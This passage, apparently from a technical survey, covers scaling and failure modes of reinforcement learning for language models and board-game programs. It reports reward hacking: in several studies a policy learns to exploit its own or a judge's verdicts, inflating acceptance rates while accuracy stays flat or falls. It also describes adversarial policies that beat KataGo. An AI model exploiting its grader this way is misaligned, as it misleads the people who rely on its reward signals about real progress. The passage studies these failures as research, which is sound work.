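Sharpening helps for a while because the most common answer is often right. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting worked at least as well as training with the answer key. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

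The researchers tried five rewards of this kind and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

The outputs degenerated in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. With majority voting, the decline was more gradual.

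He and colleagues conclude that the starting model, rather than engineering choices, determines when the collapse comes. They trained seven models with the same settings, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RLVR. Size did not help. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

But their own results show that the settings also matter. The 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 20 steps at the smallest batch size and within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem. With eight or fewer attempts, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. The ranking of the models changed little between settings, so the starting model seems to matter a great deal, but it doesn't alone determine when a model collapses.

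Training can also collapse with an external grader, so a collapse alone doesn't prove that self-grading caused it. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with an external code grader. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This was a single run, but scores in shorter runs with several random seeds also rose and then fell. Switching from a simpler algorithm to GRPO improved the final results, but the score still ended each 20-step stage about 17 points below its peak in that stage.

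The training reward moved differently in the two kinds of collapse. In Lin's runs it fell, which suggests unstable optimisation. In the majority-vote runs it kept rising as accuracy fell, so the optimiser was still working and the problem was the reward itself.

### When checking is easier than answering

Self-grading can do more than sharpen if a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. It is large in Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a correct expression can take many attempts, while checking one takes a short calculation.

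He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the policy learned to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the model's true accuracy on the puzzles rose throughout. A 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The base model of the same size improved with one grading prompt but not with another, so the gap also depends on how well the model carries out the check.

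Checking is harder when a wrong answer looks much like a right one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school mathematics problems with its written reasoning suppressed, which kept its accuracy low. The same model judged the answers without an answer key and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. After two rounds, it accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

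Zhou's figures also show that the gap shrank during training. At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to about 28%. After training, the judge's verdicts had lost nearly all their information about which answers were right. It still accepted about 96% of the right answers, but also 91% of the wrong ones, so the same filtering would have raised accuracy by only about one point.

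Adding other judges helped only partly. Zhou combined models from three families into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. In one run, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after.

The setting was extreme. The difference between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a weak policy leaves the most room for inflated scores. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the difference was only 9 to 13 points. With a Gemma model, the judge's scores became inflated in three of five runs.

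The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the inflated scores. Even when Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by only three points. Each round used 128 questions, so the model was unlikely to learn much even from a perfect reward. The experiment clearly shows that training against such a judge makes its verdicts unreliable, but it doesn't show how much the model might have learned from a longer run with a better judge.

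Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is judging prevents most of the false acceptances. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write its answer down first. It could solve 93% of these problems itself, far more than the same model could with its reasoning suppressed. On programming problems, the rule made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A judge that has to solve the problem first can only be as good as its own solutions, which removes much of the advantage that checking was supposed to have over solving.

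### Gains beyond the model's own vote

He and colleagues found that a model trained with majority voting can beat the original model's vote, so the training must do more than sharpen the answers to each problem separately. They trained two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, without the answers.

| Model | Original model, majority of 1,024 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
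|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The proof of sharpening assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. In practice, training on one problem also affects the answers to others, so a wrong majority answer can become right. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time. The model's most confident answers to these problems were mostly wrong, yet each time it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

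Small training sets also prevented the collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, a model trained by majority vote stayed stable for all 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to a decline. The researchers suspect that a model can memorise a few dozen answers without changing its general behaviour much.

Some of these gains can't come from correct labels. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on them still raised scores on two competition tests. They cite earlier work that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format, which wrong labels can also teach.

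The AIME gain is also small in absolute terms. The 7-billion-parameter model's 17-point lead over its original vote amounts to about five problems, and the model had practised on the same AIME problems 100 times. Some evidence suggests that the benefit carries over, since training on 40 problems from a different competition, again without the answers, also improved AIME scores. He and colleagues recommend self-generated rewards for brief adaptation to a small set of problems, and look to external checks for longer training.

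## Self-play in games: steady gains per tenfold of compute, with limits

The rules of a board game determine who won, and a computer can check the result almost instantly, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from them without human judges or an answer key. With this kind of training, playing strength has often risen by a nearly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training compute until the program played perfectly. There are exceptions, and some don't show up in the usual measure of strength.

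### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates the final result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random parameters and gave the program only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. Training then repeats four steps:

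1. The search simulates many continuations from the current position. It prefers moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has tried less often.
2. The program picks a move according to how often the search tried each one. It does the same for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules score it as −1, 0 or +1.
4. The optimiser adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its values closer to the actual result.

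The loss for one position combines the two lessons:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value estimate, and π and p are the move probabilities from the search and the network, respectively. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the search finds that A loses a piece a few moves later and spends 80 of its 100 simulations on B. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 20% for A and 80% for B. In similar positions, the network will now rate B higher before any search, so the next search starts from a better guess. Unlike a majority vote, which only reinforces the answer a model already gives most often, the search can overturn the network's first choice, because it follows the consequences of each move under the real rules and the results of finished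 games correct the value estimates it relies on.

In AlphaZero's self-play, both sides use the latest network, so a careless move that goes unpunished early in training starts to lose games once the opponent learns to exploit it. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, adopted a new network as the opponent only after that network had won by a margin of 55%, a test that AlphaZero dropped.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to generate games and 64 to train AlphaZero's networks. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

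### Elo ratings

Since a program's win rate against itself can't show progress, researchers use Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. The expected score of player i against player j, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400) )

where r_i and r_j are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one.

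Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so researchers choose the zero point. The scale also has no maximum, so an Elo rating, unlike a percentage, can rise as long as a player keeps beating its earlier versions. This partly explains why gains in games look steadier than gains on a test. If Elo rises by a constant amount per tenfold of compute, each player wins the same share of games against the player with a tenth of its compute, at any level of play.

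The formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. If one player always chose rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three would get the same rating, and the formula would predict an even match for every pair, although the same player in each pair would win every time.

### Rising until perfect play

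In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because the board can be any size and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 upwards and rated them on a scale with MoHex at zero.

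For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. This rating started flat at the level of random play, rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. The same slope fitted all seven board sizes, and fits to the smaller boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones. The boards differed mainly in the compute needed for perfect play, which rose about sevenfold with each extra row and column. A 9 × 9 board therefore needs over 100,000 times as much compute as a 3 × 3 board.

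Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. That model implies a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, somewhat less than the slope he measured, and Jones accepts that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line and levelled off, while the best rating across all networks kept rising with compute. A plateau in one run was therefore little evidence of how far self-play could go with a larger network.

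Extra training also replaced search during play. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, down to a minimum of one position.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game where players also rotate a quarter of the board each turn. In both games, playing strength, measured as odds of winning, grew as compute to the power 0.55. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added 400 × 0.55 = 220 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 78% against a player with a tenth of the compute. When they varied network size with ample training, the trend in Connect Four held until play was within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

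No one has established why the slope is steeper in Hex. The games differ, and Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks, whereas Neumann and Gros varied only the width. The slope is not the same for all self-play systems. The straight-line trend is better supported. Neumann and Gros also rated their Connect Four networks using only games against versions of the solver, and the trend with network size barely changed.

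Their results also suggest that some plateaus occur because the network is too small for the compute used to train it. The best network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute called for a network about four times as large. A network trained beyond its best point continued to improve, but a larger one would have gained more from the same compute. AlphaZero's published training curves are nearly flat for a long stretch at the end, and Neumann and Gros suggest that its networks may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. They extrapolated this estimate from small games and simpler networks to chess and Go, so network size is only a possible explanation for AlphaZero's plateaus.

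### How often positions occur

Every game of Connect Four starts from the same empty board. There are seven possible positions after one move and 49 after two, and most later positions hardly ever recur. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that the frequency of positions follows Zipf's law, which is better known from word frequencies. A position's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, where rank 1 is the most common position and α is between about 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 1, the tenth most common position occurs a tenth as often as the most common one.

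The networks judged the common positions most accurately. This is surprising because common positions come early in the game, when a conventional search needs far more time to work out who should win. Larger networks made smaller errors overall. The results fit a theory that language models learn the parts of a task in order, from most to least common. A larger network can learn more parts, but each additional part is needed less often, so the returns are regular but diminishing.

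To test whether the frequency of positions is connected to how fast Elo rises with network size, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained Connect Four players chose their moves. This altered both, but they did not find an exact formula linking them.

In Oware and Checkers, by contrast, Elo rose with network size and then fell. Players capture pieces until few remain, so the same nearly empty endings recur across many games and are among the most common positions. In Oware, larger networks evaluated the endings more accurately and the openings less accurately. The largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Better evaluation of endings helps little, since a search can solve most of them without much help from the network.

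Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the cause. The researchers suspect that endings are harder to forget because their values stay fixed, while the value of an opening changes as play improves. But removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so this explanation is incomplete.

### Steady Elo without an opponent

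Elo can also compare programs that never play each other. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on Starpilot and Craftax, two single-player video games with automatically generated levels. They ran every agent on the same reserved levels, counted the higher scorer in each pair as the winner of that level, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

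Ratings rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At those rates, an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80% of the time in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. The average raw score was much less regular. In Craftax, a straight line fitted it poorly and predicted the scores of larger runs very inaccurately.

A game's designers decide how many points each achievement earns. A slight improvement in skill may open a new area full of rewards and sharply raise the average score, while a larger improvement elsewhere may add almost nothing. Elo ratings are based only on which agent did better on each level, regardless of the margin. This removes most of these jumps, but also loses information about how much better the agent has become at the task.

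The two largest runs used 100 times more compute than the largest runs behind the fitted lines, and both ended about 80 points below the prediction. In Craftax, with network sizes set by the same rule, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 123 points, just over half the expected 224. This may be the start of a plateau, or the rule may have given a poor network size, since the researchers tried only one at that scale. The largest Craftax run still set a record of 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it used 135 billion frames of play rather than 4 billion.

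Despite the smooth trend, the larger of two networks in Craftax did better at a low compute budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change of skill. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to reach the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from processing more frames with the same compute. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for every environment.

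### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues compare this behaviour to ray interference (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), an effect that needs two conditions. First, improvement on one part of a task must make performance on another part worse, which can happen when both use the same parameters. Second, the system must generate its own training data, so that poor performance on a part produces few useful examples of it.

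Their simplest case has two situations, each with one right action out of two. J1 and J2 are the probabilities of acting correctly in each. With one shared parameter, they change at the rates

rate of J1 = 2·J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

rate of J2 = 2·J2²(1 − J2)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

Suppose J1 is 0.5 and J2 is 0.1. The rates are about +0.10 and −0.006, so the stronger skill grows while the weaker one shrinks. The interference disappears once the first skill is fully learned, but by then J2 may have fallen to 0.05, where it grows at a rate of only 0.0045. Total performance then stays almost flat until the second skill starts growing faster.

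Supervised learning showed no such plateaus in this example, because it supplies the right action even when the system almost never chooses it. Using a separate network for each of the two situations also removed the plateaus. In a version with eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. Someone who stopped a run during a plateau could easily mistake it for the asymptote.

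### Cycles of strategies

In games like rock-paper-scissors, where strategies beat each other in a cycle, self-play can return to strategies it had abandoned. A program that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one, but the last is no better than the first. In theory, idealised forms of self-play reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training isn't guaranteed to.

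One remedy is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of only its latest version. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against such a population, called a league. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that population methods may leave fewer weaknesses than ordinary self-play, while using more compute.

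Wang and colleagues found a cycle that includes KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacking program beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but human amateurs beat the attacking program. Some researchers had expected cycles to matter less in games such as Go as players become stronger.

### KataGo's blind spot

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version caused KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

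The next version of the attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games with 10 million steps per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

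KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of training games. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against the updated program at a low search setting. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the program at 4,096 search steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences.

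| Defence | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More added positions, to May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
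| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network type (vision transformer) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks all use rings and differ in ways a human player would find minor.

The defences made attacks harder. Against the program hardened in nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps. Defending against a known attack took little compute. But each defence failed to generalise to a new version of the same attack, even though Tseng and colleagues usually used much less compute on the attack than on the defender.

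The transformer result makes it unlikely that the original network design alone caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that shares a program's strengths and misjudgments gives it little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They have not tested this directly, and deep learning in general remains a possible cause. Either way, a program's rating against similar programs can rise for years without revealing a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit.

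### What games supply

These programs learn under unusually good conditions. The rules score every finished game exactly, so a program can't raise its score by exploiting a judge's errors, as a policy can with a reward model. Every game also leads to new positions, whereas a fixed set of mathematics problems eventually repeats. Simulation takes little enough compute to provide both the training games and the search.

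An equally strong opponent keeps games at the right difficulty. If one side wins 99% of the time, it learns very little from most games, just as GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that are all correct. Language models that write their own problems need another way to find tasks of the right difficulty, and usually a separate check on the answers.

The Starpilot and Craftax agents had no opponent and did not use AlphaZero's search, yet their Elo rose about as fast with compute as it did in Connect Four. The similar slopes may be a coincidence, given how different Hex's slope was. But the result suggests that exact scores, fresh levels and fast simulation can support steady gains over a wide range of compute even without self-play.

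## How RLVR scores grow with training compute

A verifier can check mathematics answers with few errors, and about as quickly as a program can determine who won a board game. But a language model usually trains on a fixed set of problems, and its pass@1 must eventually level off. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out where this happens and whether short runs can predict the results of longer ones.

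### Predicting a run from its first half

Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they kept 1,000 for testing. One pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours in most runs, so the longer runs repeated them many times. The researchers first compared design choices one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which they trained with for 16,000 GPU-hours at a time and finally for 100,000.

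ScaleRL combines existing methods. In a standard run, 64 processors generate rollouts while 16 others update the policy. The generating processors receive each new version of the policy immediately, even halfway through a rollout, so neither group is idle for long. When the reasoning in a rollout gets too long, the software inserts a sentence instructing the model to stop and answer. The recipe drops problems from later passes once the policy solves them at least 90% of the time. It also replaces the usual clipping rule with a loss called CISPO, which limits a token's weight but keeps the token in the update.

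In the longest run, scores after the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely followed the sigmoid fitted to the earlier scores and levelled off near 0.65. A power law had predicted 1.0, which was too high because a power law describes only the late part of such a curve. Far beyond the midpoint the two formulas are almost the same, and a power law fitted only to a late stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, gave the right asymptote. When the fit also included earlier scores, the steep middle of the curve made the estimated asymptote too high.

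Three identical ScaleRL runs gave asymptotes that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

The prediction was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. On the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% of it after 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most about three percentage points to the score. The researchers predicted the standard 16,000-hour run from its first 8,000 hours, by which point it had also made about 90% of its gain. The experiments show that a sigmoid can predict where a curve will settle once the curve has begun to flatten, but they are much weaker evidence for predictions from the steep part.

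### What raised the asymptote

The table compares several of the larger runs. The first row is the standard recipe, and each of the others changes one thing.

| Run | Fitted asymptote | GPU-hours to half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per round, outputs up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per round | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per round | 0.645 | 10,909 |
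| Outputs up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |
| Mathematics and programming together (mathematics score) | 0.595 | 2,896 |

Larger batches and longer outputs both raised the asymptote by more than the noise, but they slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, after 5,000 GPU-hours the standard run had made 79% of its total gain, while the run with 2,048 rollouts per round had made only 21% of its own. Anyone who compared the two at that point would probably choose the standard run, even though its asymptote is lower.

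In the shorter comparisons, the choice of loss function and the numerical precision also changed the asymptote. The processors that generate rollouts run different software from those that update the policy, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences distort the ratio of new to old probability used in each update. Higher precision in the last layer raised the asymptote by reducing them. CISPO and a related loss, GSPO, clearly beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits. DAPO's asymptote rose as the researchers loosened the upper limit, then fell as they loosened it further.

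Khatri and colleagues conclude that most other choices, such as how to average the loss or scale the advantages, mainly change how fast a run approaches its asymptote. Their own later tests blur this distinction. Starting from the full ScaleRL recipe, they reversed one choice at a time and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every asymptote stayed within about 0.02 of the others, even with the older loss or the lower precision. Some of the improvements apparently correct the same faults, so that removing one does little harm while the others remain. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 with higher precision therefore says more about a numerical problem in the starting recipe than about how far reinforcement learning can go. (Precision did matter again on the larger model.)

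That larger model, Llama 4 Scout, uses only some of its parameters for each token. With the same recipe, it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using one sixth of the RL compute. This comparison excludes pretraining compute, and Scout was already a stronger model before RL. But it shows that the smaller model's plateau near 0.65 on the held-out problems was not the limit of the method. The fitted ceiling applies only to one model and one set of training data. The researchers did not vary the number of mathematics problems, so they could not tell how much a larger set would have raised the ceiling.

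### Rising held-out scores, flat outside tests

The 1,000 held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Small-batch runs stopped improving early on outside tests even while their held-out scores kept rising, a problem that larger batches avoided.

The two measures can diverge because a policy may keep improving on the kinds of problem in its training collection while learning little that helps on others. The reason batch size matters is less clear. A batch of 2,048 rollouts did much better on outside tests throughout than a batch of 768, but entropy fell at almost the same rate per round with both, so a loss of variety in the outputs does not seem to explain the difference. Longer outputs and larger models also seemed to help the gains carry over to outside tests.

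So an asymptote fitted to held-out problems can overstate how long a run remains useful. A small-batch run may already have plateaued on the tests its developers care about while the fitted curve still predicts gains on held-out problems.

### Model size and repeated problems

Tan and colleagues measured how the returns change with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO, and ran each configuration three times. For each model, the error rate L on 500 held-out problems fell roughly as a power of the training compute C:

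log L = −k · log C + constant

k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Here N is the number of parameters, and k sets how fast the error rate falls. As N grows, k approaches Kmax. One fit to the base models gave a Kmax of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion, which implies the following returns:

| Parameters | k | Relative fall in error rate per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
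| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 27% |

For a model with 32 billion parameters, ten times the compute would cut a 50% error rate to about 40%. Larger models gain more from each tenfold increase, but the advantage shrinks as size grows. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters doubles the gain, while more than doubling the size again adds only three points. For a while, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one at equal compute because it completed more rounds.

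The upper limit on k, Kmax, is a projection from models whose k values are all below it. Leaving the largest model out of the fit changed the estimate from 0.135 to 0.152. Llama 3 models followed the same formula with a lower limit, between 0.074 and 0.091, so the fitted values do not transfer from one model family to another.

In a separate experiment on 7-billion-parameter models, Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training constant and varied the number of different problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times made no clear difference to the final error rate, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. The runs lasted about 100 rounds of 512 problems, so 25 repetitions correspond to roughly 2,000 different problems and 100 to roughly 500. A shortage of problems therefore need not stop progress immediately, although a much longer run might exhaust the same 2,000.

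Scores rose on other mathematics tests, from grade-school questions to competition problems, but barely changed on programming and science tests. On logic puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter models got worse as training continued.

### Problems, attempts and rounds

A fixed budget can pay for more problems per round, more attempts at each problem, or more rounds. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare these options on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts:

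total rollouts = problems per round × attempts per problem × rounds

With 32 problems per round, about a million rollouts allow 4,096 rounds with 8 attempts at each problem, or 64 rounds with 512 attempts. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more attempts started slowly but kept improving over a wider range of compute. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the compute budget until it reached a limit. On problems that the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of its attempts, that limit was 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further gain.

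On hard problems, which the model solved in at most about 6% of its attempts, the best number of attempts per problem stopped rising earlier. When the model made very many attempts at each problem, much of the compute went to problems it still never solved, and the researchers got better average scores from fewer attempts and more frequent updates.

On the easier set, extra attempts mainly increased the share of problems that the model solved four times out of four, while on the hard set they increased the share that it solved at least once in four.

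Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of more attempts per problem to less interference between problems, which resembles the interference between skills in video games. At equal compute, runs with 8 attempts per problem improved very unevenly and still almost never solved some of the easier problems. Runs with 128 attempts improved more evenly.

These results seem to conflict with those of Khatri and colleagues, who varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 and saw almost no effect. But they covered a much narrower range and kept the total number of rollouts per round constant, so more attempts meant fewer problems. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues also fixed the total, extra attempts still helped in long runs on the easier problems, but they found no consistent pattern on the hard ones.

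Scores on held-out problems can plateau because the budget was divided poorly, and a run with more attempts per problem may keep improving. The size of the problem set separately limits how many attempts are useful. With 6,000 problems, scores kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with only 500 problems the best number was 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

### Whether a ceiling can be predicted

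Shen and colleagues, who trained small models on chess puzzles, argue that researchers can reliably identify a ceiling only if a run lasts long enough to approach it. They could estimate ceilings only for their smallest models, which had 20 million parameters. The larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. The successful predictions of Khatri and colleagues are consistent with this, because their longest run had made more than nine tenths of its gain before the prediction began.

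Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested predictions at an earlier stage, in the two runs where a sigmoid and a log-linear curve had fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. They had trained one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run flattened, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on two mathematics tests, on a planning test and on average.

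In mathematics, the predictions stayed accurate up to about twice the compute used for fitting. In programming and planning they were much less reliable, and individual tests were more erratic than the averages. This is a harder check than the one Khatri and colleagues used, because the scores come from outside tests rather than problems held out from the training collection.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model of training, in which the policy chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a short enough stretch of training, with a possible error that grows with the square of the stretch's length. This would explain why both fitted the early scores.

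Tan and colleagues fit two formulas to the same runs about equally well, but the formulas imply different limits for pass@1. Their power law implies a limit of 100%, while the S-shaped curve in their appendix has a minimum error rate that keeps pass@1 below 100%.

The researchers may disagree partly because they studied different parts of the same curve. Tan and colleagues trained for about one pass through the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted their curves to about two passes and stopped before the fourth. Khatri and colleagues made roughly ten passes in their 16,000-hour runs, and left the first out of their fits because scores rose almost in a straight line during it. This would explain why scores rise in a straight line in short runs but flatten in long ones. The number of passes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues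 were nearly the same length and only one flattened.

### What pretraining contributes

Most of these studies start from finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size or design. Shen and colleagues instead pretrained their own chess models, with 20 to 680 million parameters, on different amounts of human play. They then gave all the models the same supervised training on examples of reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. This produced 36 combinations.

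Models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning they were better at predicting moves in human games, almost always had a higher pass@1 after a given amount of reinforcement learning (RL). This correlation grew stronger as RL compute increased.

Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. At a given model size, ten times as many tokens raised this gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Model size had a weaker effect.

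A higher asymptote could explain part of this, since it leaves more room for scores to rise. For the ten 20-million-parameter models, the fitted asymptotes ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The models had the same size and later training, so a plateau at 0.12 reflects how little the model had learned from human games before reinforcement learning began.

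The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total compute available. When the total was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best results. As the total grew, pretraining also ran into diminishing returns, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the smallest models.

Shen and colleagues checked the pattern in language with a 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text. They applied reinforcement learning to versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, and again the versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. It is uncertain how far the relationship extends to larger models. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when the researchers predicted single chess runs from all the others, but nearly 5 points when they predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs from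 the smaller models.

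## Why group-relative training runs out of signal

GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and the optimiser can use only the differences between them. As training makes the attempts more alike, these differences disappear. A run can therefore stall even with an accurate verifier, plenty of compute and many problems still unsolved.

### Groups with nothing to compare

When all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the rollouts use compute without changing the model.

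If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group have the same result is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 70% or 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Successful training raises pass rates on problems from 50% towards 99%, where most groups of 16 answers provide no signal. Problems that the model almost never solves provide little signal from the start. As the model's outputs lose variety, some problems that it used to solve occasionally can also become ones it almost never solves.

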